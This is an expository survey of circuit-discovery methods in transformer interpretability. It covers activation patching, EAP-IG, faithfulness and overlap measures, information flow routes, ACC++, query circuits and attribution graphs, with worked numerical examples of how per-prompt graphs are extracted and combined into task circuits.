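# Prompt-specific and task-general routes in pruned transformer graphs

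## Transformer graphs, pruning and what a circuit claim says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In this field, a circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformer language models, which take in a text and predict the next word. Researchers draw the model's computation as a graph, remove the parts that made little difference to the prediction, and study what remains. They can do this for a single prompt or for a set of prompts that pose the same kind of problem. The resulting graphs may differ, and researchers disagree about what the differences mean.

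### The residual stream and the graph

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between token positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can hold information about a name near the start. An MLP block processes each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, MLP blocks often transform features or retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

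Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector that reaches them. Each one takes the current vector as its input, computes an output and adds that output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one layer with input $x$,

$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

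After the last layer, the stream equals the embedding plus the output of every head and MLP block. Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products.

The input to any head or MLP block is the sum of the embedding and one term from each earlier component. A researcher can therefore draw the model as a graph, with each component as a node and each term as an edge, and can change one term in one sum while leaving all the others as they were.

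Even small models have a lot of edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The number is this high because each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each input receives an edge from every earlier component. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it moves. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 386,713 edges by the count in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026).

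The number of paths is far larger. A path is a chain of edges from the embedding to the logits. For a model with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues could write out the whole computation as a sum over paths and interpret each one. Deep models have too many paths for this approach. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) showed that $n$ residual blocks give $2^n$ paths, because a path can either pass through each block or skip it. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through any one of twelve heads at each attention layer or through none, and then through the MLP block or around it. That makes 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$.

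These paths also do not simply add up to the output. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) covers the case in which every block is linear and a network with $L$ blocks is a sum of $2^L$ separate paths. Attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear, so plain unrolling yields only about as many terms as there are blocks. A path in a transformer graph is best understood as a route by which one part can affect another, and the size of the effect may depend on what arrives by other routes. Researchers prune these graphs because nobody can read an entire one.

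### Activation patching

Pruning requires a measure of which edges matter. The standard one is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output.

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Predicting it is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the field's standard test case in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with slots for names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small does the task well. Over 100,000 examples, its mean logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3%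 of the time.

Patching also needs a corrupted input, a version of the prompt with the cue for the right answer removed. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The grammar and length stay the same, but "Mary" and "John" are now about equally likely to come next. The following example shows the procedure with made-up but realistic numbers.

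1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference, say 3.6.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component. The logit difference is now close to zero, say 0.2.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the output of one chosen head with the output saved from the "Sally" run. All later components compute as usual from what they now receive.
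4. Record the new logit difference. If it drops to 2.4, patching this head cost 1.2.
5. Repeat for the next component.

To test an edge instead of a whole component, the researcher passes the replaced output to only one later component, and every other component still receives the original output.

One can also run the corrupted prompt and insert activations from the original to see which of them restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the procedure above noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a later head needs signals from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does no damage because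 B still provides a signal. Transformers contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take effect only when a researcher disables the usual ones, so a small patching effect does not prove that a component was idle.

Patching can also detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects that the next word is a name behaves the same in the "John" and "Sally" versions, so the test above will miss it however much the model relies on it. Researchers sometimes avoid corrupted prompts and instead set an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. All of these methods are forms of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer corrupted prompts, partly because zeros and averages are more likely to push the model into states that it never enters in normal use. *Towards Best Practices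 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends corrupting prompts by swapping tokens, and it recommends measuring the effect with the logit difference.

### Cheap estimates: EAP and EAP-IG

Patching every edge takes at least one run of the model per edge, which is over 32,000 runs for a single prompt on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the loss as if it changed in a straight line with each edge's activation. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the attribution score is

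$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt $s$ and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. $L$ is the loss, for which one can take the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as the input to $v$ changes. The score is thus the size of the replacement multiplied by the slope. Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass (the routine that computes gradients) produce the scores of all edges at once.

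EAP's linear approximation can be badly wrong. Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation ($R^2 = 0.27$) between EAP scores and true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. In the cases they examined more closely, the loss curve bent so that its slope at the original prompt exaggerated the effect of patching.

A flat slope causes the opposite error. Imagine that an edge carries a single number, 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the loss barely moves near 1 but climbs steeply as the number falls towards 0. The gradient at the original prompt is zero, and so EAP gives the edge a score of zero, even though patching it would do real damage. Hanna and colleagues proposed a repair, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

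$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of blends, which they set to 5. If the gradients at the five blends in the imagined case are −4, −3, −1, 0 and 0, their average is −1.6. Multiplying this by the change of −1 gives a score of 1.6, and the edge stays in the graph.

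EAP-IG takes a few times more compute than EAP, but the compute still does not grow with the number of edges. Both methods require a corrupted prompt that lines up with the original (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). In Hanna and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 small on six tasks, EAP-IG scores correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, and more strongly than EAP scores did. EAP-IG still only estimates those effects, and IOI is one of the tasks where it does less well. With logit difference as the measure, the IOI circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from true patching effects soon passed 80%.

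### Faithfulness

Percentages like these express faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. To measure it, they run the original prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference that results, then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

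where $m(\text{full})$ belongs to the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ to the empty circuit, with all edges corrupted. In the IOI example these are 3.6 and 0.2. A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.0 has a faithfulness of (3.0 − 0.2) / (3.6 − 0.2), or about 0.82. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and score at least 0.85.

A circuit that leaves out edges that work against the right answer can outperform the full model and score above 1. For example, a logit difference of 3.9 would give 1.09. A circuit that does worse than the corrupted run scores below 0, so the score is not a true percentage. On a single prompt the score can become meaningless, because the model may perform almost the same on the original and corrupted versions, which makes the denominator small. Wu and Barez report a multiple-choice question where, on a measure based on the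 probability of the right option, the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and a circuit 0.10. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore about 2.2, which is little evidence of whether it captured the computation.

A highly faithful circuit may not be unique. If a model has two redundant routes to the answer, a circuit containing either route alone can score well.

### Overlap between graphs

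To compare two pruned graphs directly, most researchers use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges the graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical graphs score 1, and graphs with no common edge score 0. Two graphs of equal size that share two thirds of their edges score only 0.5. A difference in size lowers the score further. For example, a graph with 1% of the model's edges scores 0.2 against a graph with 5%, even if the larger graph contains all of the smaller one.

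It helps to know what chance alone would produce. Suppose two random graphs each hold a fraction $p$ of the model's $N$ edges. They share about $p^2N$ edges, and about $2pN - p^2N$ edges appear in at least one of them, so the expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random graphs that each keep 5% of the edges have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.026, which rises to about 0.053 if each keeps 10%. In GPT-2 small, two random graphs of 1,625 edges would share about 81 edges.

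An overlap of 0.4 is therefore far above chance, but the chance level is easy to exceed. It assumes that all edges are equally likely to survive pruning, whereas some, such as the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, are often crucial whatever the task. Hanna and colleagues often found edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between circuits for different tasks. Chance would give 0.03 even for the largest circuits they allowed, which held about 6% of the edges.

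Overlap is also a poor substitute for a transfer test, in which researchers take a circuit from one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with one for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. A symmetrical measure like Jaccard overlap misses this difference because it gives the same value in both directions.

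### The recurring tasks

Besides IOI, four tasks come up often in this literature. In the greater-than task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the model should continue with two digits above 41. The corrupted version changes the start year to end in 01, so that low numbers are no longer ruled out. In the subject-verb agreement task, the model should produce a verb that matches its subject in number. After "The keys on the cabinet", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The corrupted version has "key" in place of "keys".

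Entity binding tests whether a model keeps track of what belongs with what. In an example from *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), the prompt places a key in box D and a rose in box C and ends with "Box D contains the". The model should continue with "key". The last task is to copy a repeated sequence. If the prompt contains A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with meaningless tokens, called literal sequence copying. Copying was among the first behaviours that researchers traced to particular heads. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise its logit. They named these induction heads.

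### From one prompt to a task

A pruned graph for the sentence about Mary and John describes one prediction. Wu and Barez call such a graph a query circuit, in contrast to a capability circuit, which covers a skill. Someone who presents a query circuit claims only that, on this prompt and compared with this corrupted version, these edges accounted for most of the model's preference for "Mary".

The phrase "the IOI circuit" makes a much broader claim, since it implies that the model uses the same edges when the names change, when John comes before Mary, and when the sentence has a different frame. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that researchers habitually speak of circuits in the singular, as if each model had one stable circuit per task. The usual workflow does not test this. As Rai and colleagues note, it averages the edge scores over all prompts in a dataset and returns a single graph,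 whether or not the model treats those prompts alike. To justify the singular, researchers would need to measure how similar the graphs of individual prompts are and decide how similar they must be.

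## How a graph is extracted for one prompt

To compare the graphs of individual prompts, researchers need a method that works on one prompt at a time. Existing methods differ in how they define nodes, edges and edge importance, and in which parts of the computation they treat as constants. Information flow routes weigh the vectors that meet at each point of the residual stream. ACC++ looks for the causes of each attention weight. Query circuits apply EAP-IG to a single prompt, and attribution graphs replace the MLP blocks with smaller units that are easier to interpret.

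### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds a graph from one run of the model, without a corrupted input. The nodes are states of the residual stream. Each layer has two nodes per token position, one for the vector after attention and one for the vector after the MLP block. Each edge into a node is one of the vectors summed to produce it. The node after the MLP block has two incoming edges, the block's output and the vector that entered the block. The node after attention has many more, because each head adds a separate vector from every position it can attend to. Heads are therefore part of the edges, whereas EAP-IG treats them as nodes.

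Head $h$ moves the vector $\alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$ from position $j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight, between 0 and 1, and $f^h$ multiplies the vector at position $j$ by the head's value and output matrices. Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as constants and replace layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block, with a linear version. Their graph therefore shows what a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

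An edge is important if it lies close to the sum it helps to form. For a node $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose that three vectors meet at a node: $z_1 = (3,0)$, $z_2 = (0,2)$ and $z_3 = (1,0)$. Their sum is $y = (4,2)$, with an L1 norm of 6.

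| Edge | Distance to $y$ | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = (3,0)$ | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| $z_2 = (0,2)$ | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| $z_3 = (1,0)$ | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | 0.17 |

A threshold of 0.2 keeps $z_1$ and $z_2$ and drops $z_3$. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_3$ come from two positions that hold the same information, so $f^h$ gives (4,0) for both, and the head attends to them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the weights are swapped on another prompt, $z_1$ becomes (1,0) and $z_3$ becomes (3,0), so the method drops $z_1$ instead. The node still receives (4,2) and the computation in later layers is unchanged, but the two graphs share only one of the three edges at this node, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

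The full algorithm works from the top down:

1. Start with the last node of the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. Compute the importance of every edge into that node.
3. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and add the nodes they come from to the graph.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new node until only embeddings are left.

Ferrando and Voita set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 small. In practice, they first apply it to the vectors of single heads, then rescale the importances of the remaining heads and add up those that connect the same two nodes. MLP edges pass the threshold more easily than attention edges because the method splits the output of an attention layer into many small vectors but leaves the MLP output whole. The procedure took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with a reported 8 minutes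 for ACDC, an automated method that patches edges one by one.

The proximity formula gives no importance to vectors that oppose the sum. If a fourth vector, $(-2,0)$, joined the three in the example, the sum would fall to $(2,2)$. The new vector is 6 away from this sum, whose norm is 4, so its importance would be zero even though it halved the first coordinate. Importance is also purely local. The algorithm starts from the final vector and doesn't use a particular next word, so it returns the same graph whether a researcher wants to explain the logit of "Mary" or that of "John". An edge can survive because it is large, even if it doesn't affect the choice between the names.

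### ACC++

Treating attention weights as constant leaves out an important part of a task like IOI, where the answer depends on which name a late head attends to. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the causes of these weights. Its method, ACC++, refines attention-causal communication (ACC). ACC++ also needs only one run of the model and no corrupted input.

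Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, the score that position $d$ gives to position $s$ is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{R} (x_d^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and $\Omega$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices. The sum on the right comes from the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which breaks the matrix into $R$ pairs of directions. A pair raises the score if the vector at the attending position points along $u_k$ and the vector at the attended position points along $v_k$. Each pair can thus serve as a channel through which earlier components tell the head where to attend. Some models add bias terms or rotate the queries and keys to mark positions. Franco and colleagues fold these operations into $x_d$ and $x_s$, so one decomposition per head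 is enough.

The vector $x_d$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. A candidate signal is the part of one component's output that lies along one of the directions $u_k$. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, 64 directions and about 144 earlier components give roughly 9,200 candidates for the attending position. Candidates for the attended position are defined the same way, with $v_k$ in place of $u_k$.

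ACC++ scores the candidates with integrated gradients. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score of position $j$, and let $p_j(t)$ be the attention weight of position $j$ after all scores have been multiplied by $t$. The importance of candidate $i$ for the attention on $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,c_{ij}\Big)\,dt$$

The bracket is the amount the candidate adds to $s$ minus the average amount it adds across all positions. This matters because softmax, which turns scores into weights, responds only to differences between scores. A candidate that raises every score equally has no effect on attention, so its importance is zero. The older ACC method approximated softmax with a linear function, which brought spurious components into its graphs.

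Next, ACC++ greedily removes the candidate with the highest importance, recomputes the attention weight and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the edges of the graph. The threshold is $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of positions the head can attend to and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. Franco and colleagues used $k = 2.5$ for their main IOI experiments. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so the threshold at its last word is about 0.18, which is 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly.

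Suppose a head at that last word places 0.81 of its attention on "Mary" and spreads the rest evenly. Signal A adds 2.0 to the score of "Mary", B adds 1.5 and C adds 0.5, while D adds 3.0 to the score of every position. Removing A lowers the attention on "Mary" to 0.36. Removing B as well lowers it to 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the search stops and A and B enter the graph. The graph excludes C because the search stopped before reaching it, and D because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change where the head attends.

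To build the graph, ACC++ starts with the components that directly push the output towards the right answer. For each head among them, it finds the signals that caused the head's attention, searching the attending side and the attended side separately. Each signal comes from an earlier component, and if that component is also a head, ACC++ repeats the search there, continuing until no heads are left to trace. The graph's nodes are components, and each edge is a signal from one component to a later head along a particular direction.

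The resulting graphs are small, averaging 85 nodes and 154 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 205 and 639 with ACC. In Gemma-2 2B, the average number of edges falls from 7,086 to 215. Most signals use a single direction, and a language model could often find a short description that fitted the texts where a signal was strong. In a statistical test against random texts, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small counted as interpretable, but only 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B did. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive because another language model judged them.

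Greedy removal recomputes only one head's attention weights and leaves every other output in the model unchanged, so it does not test whether a signal affects the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately by removing signals during real runs on IOI, which changed performance far more than removing random signals did. The edges also cover only attention. ACC++ can identify an MLP block as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused the block to write it, and it has no edges for the information that a head copies once it has attended.

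### Query circuits and Best-of-N sampling

Wu and Barez use the standard graph of components and edges. They score each edge with EAP-IG on one prompt and its corrupted version, and keep the highest-scoring edges up to a fixed budget. They freeze nothing in the model, so an edge's score can include its effect on later attention weights.

This direct approach works poorly. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits for single IOI prompts recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on their prompts. A circuit of the same size based on scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 65% refers to performance on the whole dataset, where overshooting on one prompt can offset a shortfall on another.

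Wu and Barez give two reasons for the gap. First, the gradients on a single prompt are noisy, so an edge that carries irrelevant information may get a high score. Averaging over many prompts dilutes scores that are high only occasionally. Second, EAP-IG scores each edge separately, although edges work in combination. Smoother gradients cannot fix this second problem, and raising the number of blends in EAP-IG to as many as 1,000 did not help on exam questions.

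The need for combinations also explains why a paraphrase's circuit can succeed where the prompt's own circuit fails. Suppose the information that identifies "Mary" has to pass through three edges in a row, and EAP-IG ranks them 400th, 700th and 1,020th. A circuit of 1,000 edges leaves out the third, so including the other two doesn't help. On a paraphrase, slightly different scores may put the third edge in 980th place. The paraphrase's circuit then contains the whole chain and does well on the original prompt. Wu and Barez compare this to a lottery, because the scores only roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, and small changes near the cut-off determine whether the circuit works.

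Their solution, Best-of-N sampling, buys more tickets:

1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt, usually nine.
2. Compute EAP-IG scores separately for the prompt and for each paraphrase.
3. Build one circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the most faithful one.

For IOI, the paraphrases are other prompts from the dataset. For exam questions, GPT-4o rewrites the question and leaves the answer options unchanged. The corrupted version replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so that the edges found are those that connect the question to the options.

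Wu and Barez tested the method on nine subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, recovered about 60% of its performance on a question, by a measure that penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the total, to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the total, recovered about 40% of the model's performance on astronomy questions.

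Best-of-N picks the circuit that scores best on the prompt it is meant to explain, so some of the gain could be luck. Luck alone cannot explain the results, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 20% on the astronomy questions until it held more than 50,000 edges. However, adding random noise to the scores, or replacing some of a circuit's edges at random, also produced small faithful circuits, although paraphrases worked better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from trying several variants of a nearly faithful circuit, in which case the chosen set of edges is one of many that would have worked.

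For a randomly chosen IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the whole dataset, one from the prompt and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random circuits of this size would almost never share even one. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the prompt's own. Averaging the scores of the prompt and its paraphrases, which might recover such edges, did no better than using the prompt alone. Wu and Barez suspect that averaging also lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

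### Attribution graphs over transcoder features

A head or MLP block can do many unrelated things in different texts, so using it as a node may explain little. Single neurons are often no clearer, because many respond to a mixture of concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses learned units called features. These come from a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLP blocks with only a few units active at a time. Many of these units correspond to recognisable concepts.

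Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP output, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. About a hundred features are active at each token position. Replacing all MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, but its errors accumulate over the layers. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

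Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. To the general replacement model, they add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's approximation. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

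The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers the simpler case in which each transcoder writes to one layer only. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top}\, J\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads from. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from one place to the other. If $s$ has an activation of 2 and each unit of it adds 0.3 to the input of $t$, the edge weighs 0.6. With attention and normalisation frozen, these effects are linear, so the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its input. EAP-IG offers no such guarantee,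 but the exactness here applies to the local replacement model. The original model may reach the same output in another way.

For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning ranks nodes by their total influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) both keep the features that together explain 80% of the effect on the final logit, then the edges that explain 95% of what remains. If five features account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the effect, the first three stay because they add up to 80%.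 With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine in ten nodes and lose 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

With this kind of cut-off, the graph is small when a few features dominate and large when influence is spread thinly. Jaccard overlap between graphs therefore reflects differences in size as well as content. Query circuits avoid this problem by fixing the number of edges, but they then include trivial edges on some prompts or leave out important ones on others.

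Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a route traced backward ends when it reaches one. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses their total influence as a rough measure of how much of the computation the features fail to explain. Transcoders also take a lot of compute to train, and some researchers build the same kind of graph from the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the two on 30 prompts, using a score that rises as less of the influence passes through error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another did not.

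### What each method can miss

| Method | Node | Edge | An edge is important if | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Residual stream at one position | A vector added to the stream | It lies close to the resulting sum | Attention weights; a linear version of normalisation |
| ACC++ | Component | A component's output along one direction | Removing it lowers an attention weight | The outputs of all components |
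| Query circuits | Component | The output of one component as input to another | Corrupting it would change the answer | The choice of corrupted input |
| Attribution graphs | Feature, embedding, error term or logit | A linear effect | It has a large share of the influence on the output | Attention patterns, normalisation and error terms |

The methods identify many of the same prominent parts of the model, and their results differ mostly because of what each method leaves out. Ferrando and Voita found that routes for IOI consist largely of heads that earlier work had identified by patching. Franco and colleagues report high overlap between ACC++ circuits and circuits from several patching methods.

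Frozen attention is the largest gap in attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph contains clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph cannot include. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how language models extract and store facts from conversations. In the smallest model they tested, they found no sign that the traced features contributed to extracting facts, but because they held attention fixed, they limit this finding to the MLP pathway.

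Query circuits measure a difference between two prompts, while the other three methods measure contributions to a single run. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit of every name at the end of the IOI prompt, and another adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" alone. The first head contributes more to the "Mary" logit, but it contributes nothing to the preference for "Mary" over "John". Because it behaves the same in the "John" and "Sally" versions, patching cannot detect it, and a query circuit can omit it without losing faithfulness.

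Whether this omission is a mistake depends on what the graph should explain. The first head helps explain why the model produces a name at all, and the second explains why it produces this particular name. Information flow routes can include both heads, and Ferrando and Voita show how to separate them by also extracting routes for the contrast prompts. In IOI, this comparison removes some heads that lie on nearly all routes.

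The result still depends on the contrast. In the greater-than task, Ferrando and Voita first used the standard corrupted version, in which the start year ends in 01. The same heads remained important, which makes sense because the model must still rule out 00. When they used a start year ending in 00 instead, the heads that earlier work had linked to the comparison became less important.

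## How per-prompt graphs are combined into a task circuit

Extraction produces one set of edge scores per prompt, often several hundred sets for a single task. Some rules for combining them into a task circuit average the scores and then prune once, while others prune each prompt's graph and then combine the graphs. The choice of rule makes little difference when the graphs are nearly the same for every prompt, but when they differ, two rules can produce quite different circuits from the same data, including some that match no individual prompt's graph.

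Every rule also needs a way to match an edge in one graph to the same edge in another. This is easy when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, because every prompt runs through the same ones. When graphs have a separate node for each token position, as information flow routes do, researchers must first align the positions across prompts, which may differ in length.

### An example with two families of prompts

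Suppose a dataset contains two equally large families of prompts, and only four edges ever matter. Their attribution scores are as follows.

| Edge | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1.0 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| d | +0.8 | −0.8 |

A positive score means the edge helps the right answer, and a negative score means it hurts. Edge d might, for instance, favour whichever name comes first in the sentence, which helps when an IOI prompt begins "When Mary and John" and hurts when it begins "When John and Mary". If each prompt's graph consists of the three edges with the largest absolute scores, the first family has the graph {a, c, d} and the second has {b, c, d}.

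To calculate faithfulness by hand, suppose also that the effects of edges add up and that the empty circuit has a logit difference of zero, although real transformers are not this simple. The full model then has a logit difference of 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 on the first family and 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.8 on the second, for an average of 1.6.

### Averaging the scores

The usual rule takes the mean score of each edge over all $n$ prompts,

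$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

and keeps the top-ranked edges. As Rai and colleagues describe the standard workflow, researchers generally choose the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%, on prompts they held back for testing.

In the example, the means are 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b, 0.6 for c and 0 for d, so a three-edge circuit is {a, b, c}. No prompt uses a and b together, and the circuit omits d, which is in every prompt's graph. Ranking the means by absolute value would still omit d, because its mean is zero.

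Faithfulness over the whole dataset does not show this. The circuit has a logit difference of 1.6 on both families, since only one of a and b is active at a time. That is too low for the first family, where its faithfulness is 0.67, and too high for the second, where it is 2.0. But the circuit's average logit difference is 1.6, the same as the full model's, so its faithfulness over the whole dataset is 1.0.

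The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If the first family made up three quarters of the dataset, the means would be 0.75, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule would return {a, c, d}. The first family does use this graph, but it omits b, the edge that the other prompts depend on most. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use.

One way to stop scores from cancelling is to average their absolute values:

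$$\bar{s}_{\text{abs}}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s(e; x_i)|$$

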